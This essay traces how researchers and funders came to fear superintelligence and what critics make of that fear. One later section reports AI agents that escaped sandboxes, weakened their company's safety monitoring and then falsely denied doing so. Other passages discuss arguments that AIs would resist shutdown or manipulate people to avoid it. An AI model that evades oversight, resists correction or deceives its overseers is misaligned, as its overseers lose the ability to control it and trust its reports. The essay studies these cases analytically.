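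Forbes (2009) reported that by 2009 the Summit had moved to New York, where more than 800 people attended and a weekend ticket cost $498. The talks listed in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* range from regenerating mice to quantum computing. At the 2007 Summit, Ben Goertzel spoke on reaching a positive Singularity in nine years "if we really, really try", and Yudkowsky spoke on the difficulty of Friendly AI.

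This mixture brought the worriers an audience they could not have attracted alone, including scientists and investors. But it won them fewer supporters than the programme suggested. Karnofsky told the institute in 2011 that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few endorsed its mission.

In December 2012 the institute sold the event to Singularity University, an educational company that Kurzweil had helped found. Timelines quotes a supporter who was glad of the sale because the event had "always" been off-topic. Within two months the institute had also dropped "Singularity" from its name, and in April 2013 it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. Enthusiasm had helped it find donors and an audience, but it now wanted the attention of computer scientists, who were more likely to respect mathematical results.

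### A university and two blogs

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Anders Sandberg joined him. Three years later, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, wrote two of its chapters, which appeared alongside chapters on asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Students could cite the book in their essays, which would have been difficult with a message to the SL4 mailing list.

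Academic form also changed the arguments. Bostrom named each claim, stated exactly what it covered and listed exceptions, so a critic could attack one step without judging its believers' whole outlook.

The Singularity Institute tried to gain the same advantages. Its staff told Karnofsky that they sought publication partly to improve their prestige. They also hoped to assemble a panel of recognised experts to make sense of research on diet and nutrition, which would show that the institute's circle could reason well about something outsiders could check.

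But the institute's caution made it harder for its staff to earn ordinary credentials. Karnofsky suggested that people with unusual insight into general AI should be able to produce something useful and harmless, such as better translation software. The staff replied that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI might help somebody build an unfriendly one. This was consistent with their beliefs, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they were hiding their best ideas or had none. OpenAI and Anthropic later proved their competence by building and selling powerful models, which the institute had been afraid to help anyone do.

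Blogging was more successful. In 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. He wrote most of the material as daily essays on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog Robin Hanson started in November 2006, and then used them as the first content for LessWrong in 2009. The institute soon called LessWrong a key place for recruiting, since many of its visiting fellows had discovered the institute there. Several of the institute's larger donors first came across it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, a novel in which Harry uses the scientific method.

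Readers of these essays learned to distrust their sense that an idea was absurd and to follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion. This raised their standing on LessWrong but made them look odd almost everywhere else. Karnofsky enjoyed the style, and his enjoyment made him wary. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled suspecting that he and the community both overrated arguments expressed in "a particular kind of language". When he tried arguments like Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" on friends, they generally found the arguments crazy in a way that was hard to refute.

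### Tallinn looks for a rebuttal

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, was the institute's most useful convert. Its staff said he had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good counterargument to its ideas, and had found no one. In the winter of 2010–11, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched up to $125,000 in donations to the institute.

In a phone call with Karnofsky in May 2011, Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and compared his position to having a terminal disease. He argued that a patient looks for a cure even if the research seems premature, and does not ask whether it will yield other products on the way. Karnofsky replied that it was more like knowing nothing about bombs while a bomb squad might be on its way, and that amateurs in that situation should probably do something else.

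Dario Amodei was also on the call, ten years before he co-founded Anthropic. He told Karnofsky and Tallinn that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI was so vague that it would most likely not apply to what actually happened. He also wondered whether attempts to prevent a disaster might cause one.

Tallinn later co-founded two organisations that study existential risk, one at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts in 2014. He also invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. His search for a rebuttal was a fair but weak test of the argument, because the experts most able to answer it might not have thought it worth their time, as Karnofsky suspected.

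### Karnofsky says no

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that could show measurable results, and first heard about AI risk that year. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame people laughed at the subject. He still did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to give money.

Some readers replied that with so much at stake, even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky called this "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky's term for being talked out of one's money by a promise that is almost certainly empty but too large to ignore. The institute's own staff also rejected this argument. The philosopher Nick Beckstead gave a better version in the comments. A voter in an American swing state may have about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet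 few people call voting irrational. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 70 million of the people then alive, so a one-in-ten-million chance of achieving that would be worth seven lives.

Karnofsky answered that he could accept small probabilities if he had some reason to trust them. He was bothered that the arguments he heard would have sounded equally good regardless of the facts about the world, the proposal or the people carrying it out.

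Karnofsky (2012) published his full case against the institute on LessWrong that May, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He began by supposing that the institute had designed a Friendly AI, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that it was safe. Even then, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if anyone switched it on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them.

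His best-known objection was that AI need not act at all. Google Maps finds the best route and displays it, and does not drive the car. Karnofsky described two kinds of program:

| Kind of program | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action best achieves the aim | Report the answer and the reasoning to a person |
| Agent | Calculate which action best achieves the aim | Carry out the action |

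He thought nearly all software worked as a tool, and that a general AI could too. People could then use it to study how to make agents safe. He accused the institute of assuming that AGI would be an agent and so steering people towards the more dangerous design.

Tallinn had replied the year before that somebody could write a trivial program that keeps asking the tool for the best next action and then performs it. His example program repeatedly asks which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to seize power. A tool is therefore safe only while nobody has both the means and a reason to connect it to the world, and companies have a reason because customers will pay for software that completes the whole task.

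Karnofsky also criticised the organisation for having few impressive endorsements or achievements, and for losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, out of a budget of $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, its new director, read a draft and told him that his complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour.

He called existential risk a promising area for donors, but he was sceptical of the people worried about superintelligence. He had not been trying to hurry its development either, so his later change of mind shows how outsiders came to accept caution rather than how enthusiasts lost their enthusiasm.

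### *Superintelligence*, Musk and Puerto Rico

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was much like the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. In August Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at MIT that developers of AI were "summoning the demon". Musk was famous for electric cars and rockets, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, but he was not an expert on AI. Stuart Russell, the co-author of the standard AI textbook, was a more important supporter. He agreed that getting machines to share human values was a real problem. Other experts were unimpressed.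 Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about superintelligence. The open letter that followed called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and said "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Someone could sign the letter without believing that AI might kill everyone, and Karnofsky did not read it as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

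The letter's vagueness probably helped it attract thousands of signatures, because researchers could call for reliable systems as a matter of good engineering without risking looking foolish by talking about extinction. Days after the letter appeared, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. The institute invited applications, and that summer it awarded about $7 million, part of it from Karnofsky's organisation, to 37 research teams. For the first time, academics in many places could win an ordinary grant to study the problem without moving to California to join a group that their colleagues thought strange.

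### Karnofsky changes his mind

By then Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell and mainly advised Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In September 2016 he published a short account of how his views had changed, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), and a much longer one.

For years he had wondered why so few AI experts shared the institute's worry. He assumed they had strong counterarguments but were not bothering to give them, and he guessed that one was the difference between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

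A hypothetical example shows why the experts' silence had misled him. Suppose that experts with a strong rebuttal would stay silent 90% of the time, because answering cranks is tedious, and that experts who had never considered the question would stay silent 95% of the time. Silence would then be very weak evidence that a rebuttal exists, because it is almost equally likely either way.

Bostrom's bestseller was a better test of whether there were unpublished counterarguments, since it gave anyone with a rebuttal a reason to publish it. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. He heard that many of Bostrom's points were new to people in the field, and reports from Puerto Rico persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He had also learned more about machine learning, and now thought that agents might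 be easier to build than tools.

The book's reception removed Karnofsky's main reason for doubt, but it did not show that the danger was real. Experts can neglect a question that turns out to be unimportant. People also risked counting the same evidence twice, because anyone impressed by the attention the book received added to the attention the next person saw.

His account is more reliable than most later recollections because he wrote it within two years of the main events, and readers can check it against what he published from 2010 to 2012. In Open Philanthropy's longer version, he quotes his guess from June 2014 that experts were neglecting the problem without good reason, so he had begun to change his mind before the book came out. He admitted that his social circle had influenced him, though he thought only slightly. He now shared a house with Beckstead, who had commented on his blog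 before working at Bostrom's institute and then at Open Philanthropy.

### Grants and careers

Karnofsky's change of mind mattered more than most people's because it moved so much money. Open Philanthropy has given about $15.9 million to MIRI, the institute he once advised people not to fund. That is by far the largest total in MIRI's *Top Contributors*; Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation have each given about $1.6 million. Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the host asked Karnofsky whether he regretted that grant. When announcing the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

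Much of the money and many of the recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Its members first became known for giving to cost-effective health charities. The movement took shape around 2012, when 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, became a full-time organisation. 80,000 Hours soon recommended work on AI risk, and a student worried about that risk could find advice, a grant and eventually a job.

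Karnofsky came to see effective altruists as Open Philanthropy's natural peers. He decided to give more weight to arguments they took seriously and to fund the growth of their community, with Beckstead in charge. The community had helped to persuade a funder, who then paid for more people to join it, and their agreement could look like further evidence for those arguments. In 2012 Karnofsky had criticised the Singularity Institute for avoiding outside tests, but his grants made it easier for a larger group to go without them.

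Dependence on a few donors had other dangers. Beckstead left to run the charitable foundation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried had become one of the movement's largest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a jury later convicted him of fraud, and effective altruism lost money and reputation. But funding for AI safety survived. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, together about 25 times MIRI's spending in 2011. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic on its safety policy, according to Clearer Thinking.

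### What the critics make of it

Several scholars doubt that caution was ever a break with enthusiasm. Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, treats both as parts of transhumanism and links transhumanists' hopes to the effort to remake liberalism after the Second World War. Her *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* includes the wish to reduce existential risk among transhumanist visions of the future, because it aims to preserve intelligence and civilisation over the long term. This account fits Bostrom well, since he became more cautious without giving up his hope of a posthuman future, but it fits Karnofsky less well, since he came to the subject from evaluating charities.

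In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field produces its beliefs. They describe overlapping groups that sustain one another through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and whose members then spread into companies and government. Karnofsky's own account supports much of this. Agreement among many AI safety researchers may therefore reflect fewer independent judgements than it appears to. This does not show that they are wrong, since most academic fields also train their own members and award their own prizes.

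Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to this community, made a broader attack the same year. They coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority). They argue that these movements form one bundle with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that people who promise utopia and people who fear extinction both help justify the race to AGI. They want engineers to build systems that have a limited purpose and that others can test.

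Gebru and Torres are right about the connections. Enthusiasts and worriers shared the Extropians list, the Summits and Thiel's money, and both believed that everything depended on superintelligence. But calling this one ideology hides the disagreement that matters most for policy, since some of these people want to build superintelligence quickly and others want a treaty against it. In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared an early version of the thesis to a conspiracy theory and pointed to the many transhumanists on the political left. Some critics of the Extropians also fear extinction from superintelligence themselves. One of them, Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, joined Gebru on a Financial Times podcast to explain why the Extropians' continuing influence worried him.

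Shared origins don't show whether an argument is sound. Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would have reason to avoid being switched off is equally sound or unsound whoever makes it, and readers can check it without knowing who funded him. Turing and Butler also worried about machines without belonging to any of these movements. Origins matter more when people take a conclusion on trust. Anyone who believes that the risk is above 10% because thoughtful people say so needs to know how those people came to agree.

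Some critics examine the arguments themselves. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) objects that the term "human values" hides conflicts between people, and that researchers who hope to align a machine with humanity seldom say whose interests should win. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a benevolent superintelligence, but less so for someone who wants to prevent one from killing everybody. Grba also sees no reason why a program would make domination its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's argument relies on instrumental convergence, in which a program seeks power only as a means to its other goals.

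Critics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harm that AI already does. The two causes sometimes share donors. Tallinn gave cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 at the time to Faculty AI, a London company in which he had invested. Fortune (2020) reported that the money would help pay for work on problems such as algorithmic bias and privacy. One gift does not show that the overall balance is right, and because the objection is about priorities, it would stand even if the risk of extinction were real.

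The most cynical charge is that AI companies warn of disaster for publicity. A company that calls its product dangerous also makes it sound powerful, and may hope for regulations that smaller rivals cannot afford. The history counts against publicity as the origin of the belief. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had nothing to sell when they reached their conclusions. Altman gave his reasons for starting an AI project in a private email. Amodei, who was sceptical in 2011, co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before he had a company of his own. A sincere belief can still become useful advertising, and the charge is more plausible for companies that warn about their products while selling them. It is least plausible for MIRI, which wants governments to close the market altogether, although MIRI also has donors to persuade.

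## What did deep learning and language models change?

The main arguments for fearing superintelligence were in print by 2003, but most leading AI researchers paid them little attention for at least another ten years. During that time, deep learning transformed their field. Deep learning means training a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, on large amounts of data instead of writing rules for it. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto used it to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Ten years later, OpenAI's ChatGPT introduced the public to language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text.

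Several eminent researchers then announced that they had been wrong about the danger. They had never been transhumanists, and most had thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about. Some had already heard the arguments about the danger without being persuaded, so their histories help show whether events can change such people's minds.

### Russell asks what happens if the field succeeds

Stuart Russell, the textbook author who signed the 2015 letter on beneficial AI, changed his mind first, and recent machines influenced him less than they did the others. Since its first edition in the mid-1990s, his textbook had ended with a section on what would happen if AI succeeded, but it reached no firm conclusion. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls becoming convinced by 2013 that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried out his ideas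 on a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London. He asked them to imagine an alien civilisation giving notice that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. People would panic, he said, yet they were hardly reacting to the expected arrival of superintelligence.

Russell wrote this six years later, but GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), which summarises his reasons at the time, supports it. He thought the case for putting off the subject had weakened over the previous five to ten years, because many areas of AI were progressing faster and companies could earn billions from small improvements. He still expected powerful AI to be good on balance, but thought the range of possible outcomes was very wide.

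Progress in AI made the question urgent for Russell, but his specific worry came from an argument about value alignment. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he was impressed by a DeepMind program that had learned within hours to play Atari games better than people, given only the screen and the goal of raising the score. If a newborn baby did that, he said, "you would think it was possessed". The argument he found most convincing was that a machine extremely good at pursuing an objective is dangerous if the objective is slightly wrong, as in Nick Bostrom's paperclip example.

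His solution was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that the idea came to him on the Paris Metro while listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. He thought that AI should improve the quality of human experience, but that a machine does not know what that is. He wanted machines to pursue people's objectives while remaining unsure what those are, and he said this uncertainty would give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

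For example, suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of causing harm, valued at −20. It can disable its off-switch and go ahead, or leave the switch alone and let the owner stop the plan if it is harmful. Stopping the plan is worth 0.

Disable the switch: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Leave it alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it expects its plan to be worthwhile. (The numbers are invented.) If it were certain the plan was good, it would expect 10 whether it left the switch alone or disabled it, and would have no reason to defer. The protection therefore depends on the owner recognising harm and on the robot never becoming confident of something false.

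Russell thought deep learning was still far from human level. In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, a podcast recorded before ChatGPT, he described MIT research on how programs recognised objects in photographs. In many cases the programs did just as well when given only a few pixels around the edge of the picture and none of the object. They had learned which backgrounds go with which objects, much like the network in Eliezer Yudkowsky's story about tanks. Russell thought superintelligence might need another five or ten major ideas, but he was alarmed anyway, because one of them could come at any time. His example was Leo Szilard, who read in the morning paper that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

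Russell also reviewed other researchers' reasons for dismissing the risk. He accepted that reasonable objections might exist but wrote, "I have yet to see such an objection" (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, 2020). Judea Pearl, a pioneer in probabilistic and causal reasoning, wrote in an endorsement that Russell's book had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns. Yoshua Bengio also endorsed the book, calling it "essential reading", but continued his research as before.

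### Bengio had already read the book

Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he gives two easily confused explanations, one about how soon he expected human-level AI and the other about why he had not worried earlier.

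Until ChatGPT, he expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. He first looked for the program's mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. He had argued in his papers that this would require something the networks still lacked, yet OpenAI had probably improved GPT-4 mostly through more computing power and more or better data. He was also working on a method that might supply whatever was still missing. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

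That large change can justify more worry even without new evidence about what goals machines would have. Suppose someone thinks superhuman AI, if built, has a 20% chance of escaping human control. If the chance of building it within twenty years is 5%, the risk over that period is 1%. If that chance rises to 90%, the risk rises to 18%. Shorter timelines also leave less time for safety research, which is a reason to raise the 20% as well.

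Bengio's other explanation is psychological. He had understood Russell's arguments in 2019 but had not absorbed what they meant for his own career, and he writes that he was "somehow looking the other way". People want to believe that their work does good, and he had built his identity around that belief. He also describes thinking about his 20-month-old grandchild. Russell had described the same resistance in 2014, when he told GiveWell that AI experts sometimes took talk of risk as an attack on their field.

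Psychological bias may explain why a good argument failed to persuade Bengio for four years, but none of this is evidence that AI is dangerous. A scientist can also become attached to a warning that has made him famous. Bengio asks people on both sides, himself included, to look for such biases. He wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

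The order of events suggests that ChatGPT led Bengio to take up the arguments again but did not replace them. He became concerned during the winter and spring, signed the letter asking for a pause, and read more about AI safety. He concluded only after this that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He called this conclusion critically important, and he could not have drawn it from the quality of ChatGPT's prose.

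### Hinton compares computers with brains

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines were thirty to fifty years or more from becoming smarter than people, but no longer did. He too had been impressed by language models, but he also had a technical reason for changing his mind, which came from his last project at the company. According to *Geoffrey Hinton*, a collection of interview notes, he was trying to design analog language models that would use much less power, and the work made him appreciate the advantages of digital ones.

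A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set the strength of each connection between its units. Training changes the weights slightly to improve the network's answers. Because weights are numbers, engineers can copy them to thousands of computers and train each copy on different data. Suppose three copies start with a certain weight at 0.50. After the copies process different documents, training produces a change of +0.03 for the first, −0.01 for the second and +0.04 for the third. Engineers apply the average change, +0.02, to every copy, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three. Doing this for every weight lets each copy benefit from documents that only the others have processed.

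This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. Brains can't do it because no two are wired alike, so copying a connection's strength from one to another would be meaningless. An analog computer has a similar problem if its learning depends on the quirks of its own circuits. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, points out that such a computer's knowledge is lost with its hardware unless a newer machine learns to imitate its answers, which is slow and difficult.

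Digital copies of a model can share what they learn far faster than people can. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they share what they have learned. Bengio puts human speech at 39 bits a second. At that rate, a person would have to talk nonstop for more than 800 years to pass on a trillion bits.

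Hinton had long assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalls suddenly realising that digital computers have something "much better than our brains". He also told the broadcaster Scott Pelley, in an exchange reprinted by Digital Scholarship, that a chatbot with about a trillion connections knows far more than a person with a hundred trillion. He took this as a sign that the chatbot has a better way of learning. But a chatbot has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, and people learn many things from far fewer examples. The comparison is therefore better evidence that machines can pool a lot of experience than that they learn more from each example.

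Engineers had been training copies of networks in parallel for years before 2023, but chatbots showed Hinton how much this method could achieve. His argument gives a reason to expect machines to overtake people in ability, but not to expect them to be hostile. Hinton recognised this, writing at the end of the same abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, that people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted control, so the most urgent research was to ensure that none ever wanted it.

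### Hofstadter expected centuries

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), had inspired many people to enter AI. He thought machines could in principle match human minds but would need hundreds of years even to come close. In the book, he guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. But IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

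In *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 podcast, Hofstadter told Kim that his core beliefs were collapsing. Programs had mastered chess and then Go, improved at translation, and begun to answer hard questions and write poetry. He still laughed at their mistakes, such as ChatGPT's "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (when *n* is 1, the number is 4). But he expected machines to become far more intelligent than people, perhaps in five years, or perhaps twenty, and as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He said he thought about this practically every day and found it terrifying.

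He was especially surprised that language models are "feed-forward", meaning signals pass through the network in one direction. His books explain the self through loops, and he had not believed that deep thought could come from a network without them. However, a language model adds each word it produces to the text it reads before choosing the next one, so the whole process contains a loop even though the network does not.

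Hofstadter's change was less sudden than the podcast suggests. The LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* notes that he had said similar things in private since at least 2014, while publicly criticising language models. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, described in a 2019 book how he told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified. His fear also differed from Russell's. He called it only "conceivable" that machines would destroy humanity, and was mainly distressed that they would make human minds seem small. Hans Moravec had looked forward to humanity handing over to cleverer successors, which Hofstadter thought might be acceptable over hundreds of years but not over a few.

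### Three public statements

Between 2023 and 2025, many of these researchers signed public statements with quite different requests. The Future of Life Institute, which had held the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting, organised the pause letter and the statement on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, organised the statement on extinction.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
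|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| When it would end | When the six months were over, or later | No end date | When scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
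| Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Sam Altman | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Yann LeCun | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The pause letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The laboratories continued, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he registered a new AI company, so signing did not always mean that someone intended to hold back.

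The newsletter Obsolete notes that Hinton and Bengio were the lead signers of the extinction statement, followed by Altman and the heads of other leading laboratories. They could sign without changing what they were doing, because the statement proposed no policy. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign the 2025 statement, which proposed one. A wider range of other people did, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

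Hinton went further in 2025, from warning about AI to signing a statement that asked governments to prohibit superintelligence. In an interview broadcast late in 2023, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he had said it was "far too late" to stop AI. He could hold both views consistently, since the statement would allow other kinds of AI.

Hinton and Bengio have since changed their minds more about solutions than about the danger. In August 2025 Hinton suggested giving AIs something like maternal instincts, because a mother and baby are the only case he knows of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it. This reversed the roles in Moravec's description of machines as humanity's children. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Such an AI resembles the "tool" that Holden Karnofsky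 recommended in 2012, and other people can likewise connect it to something that acts. In January 2026 Bengio told *Fortune* that the work had made him much more optimistic about finding a technical solution.

### Laboratory leaders ask for a slower race

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies also called for limits. They signed a statement acknowledging intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the American government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research, the process I. J. Good had expected to lead to an intelligence explosion.

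On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down and put more effort into safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei recognized that competitors might break antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and he asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them.

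Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September on behalf of paying customers across the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes a subscription less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

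The lawsuit shows why company founders could keep racing while still believing in the danger. A company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together may be sued. But a company that promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until everyone else agrees. A slowdown could also protect the companies already in front, so their leaders' support for one is weaker evidence of alarm than a decision to stop despite the harm to their own companies would be.

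### Evidence that machines misbehave

Technologists who became cautious in 2023 did so mainly because of evidence that machines were becoming capable sooner than expected. There was much less evidence that the machines had the wrong aims. In October 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) reported Hinton's prediction that AIs would learn to manipulate people to avoid being switched off. Steve Omohundro had given the theoretical reason to expect such behavior in 2007, but Hinton was still making a forecast.

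Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts that AI will rapidly take over AI research, said in a 2025 interview quoted by Prospect that people were catching AIs in lies and were "pretty sure" the AIs knew the statements were false. In late September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other computers, and that the company was pausing training for the second time. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to another Fortune report. Later that month, ABC News reported two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents had then falsely denied doing so.

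These cases matter because the agents did something their developers did not want, and some of it resembles what Omohundro predicted. An agent has a reason to get around monitoring if monitoring gets in the way of its task. But a badly trained agent with no long-term plan might do the same because it is too persistent. OpenAI suggested this explanation for the monitoring cases, though it admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The number of published cases also doesn't show how often agents misbehave unless we know how many times they had the chance. The cases are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control what their agents do, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to take over.

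Incidents from 2026 cannot explain why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds in 2023. The incidents may have influenced the laboratory leaders, but the employees' statement in July was about the speed of automated research, so even then the stated worry was partly about capability.

### Others see the same systems and are not alarmed

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had the same expertise and saw the same chatbots, but in June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thought language models lacked an understanding of the physical world and could not really plan, so improving them would not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2024 he wrote that people should have some idea how to build a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control one smarter than themselves. He left Meta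 at the end of 2025 to start a company pursuing a different approach.

His doubts about language models look weaker now that agents built on them complete long programming tasks and prove important theorems. But he also has an argument that does not depend on what the models can do. He thinks humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, not because they are intelligent, so machines will not have that desire unless somebody builds it into them.

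Russell had answered this in a 2019 public exchange on Facebook that also included Bengio. He described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though it has no desire for power. LeCun replied that designers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that they could correct their mistakes along the way. They disagreed about whether people can specify the safeguards well enough and will get the chance to fix them. Better chatbots don't settle either question, so it is not surprising that the events of 2023 changed Bengio's position but not LeCun's.

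Other critics reject the way people describe these systems. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender argues that the term began as marketing and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She points out that it covers programs for folding proteins, playing chess and generating text, which have little in common. This is a useful warning against treating progress in one of them as progress in all, but an agent that breaks out of a sandbox is a problem regardless of the term used.

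Matthew Butterick (2026), a lawyer and programmer who is suing AI companies over copyright, accepts that last point in *Big AI to humanity*. He wrote on the day of Amodei's essay that agents were already hacking their way out of containment. In 2024, he had predicted that an alignment failure was more likely to cause a catastrophe than a malicious machine. He still thinks scenarios such as an AI designing a supervirus are unhelpful, because they frighten people without showing them any realistic change in policy.

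### A position between the camps

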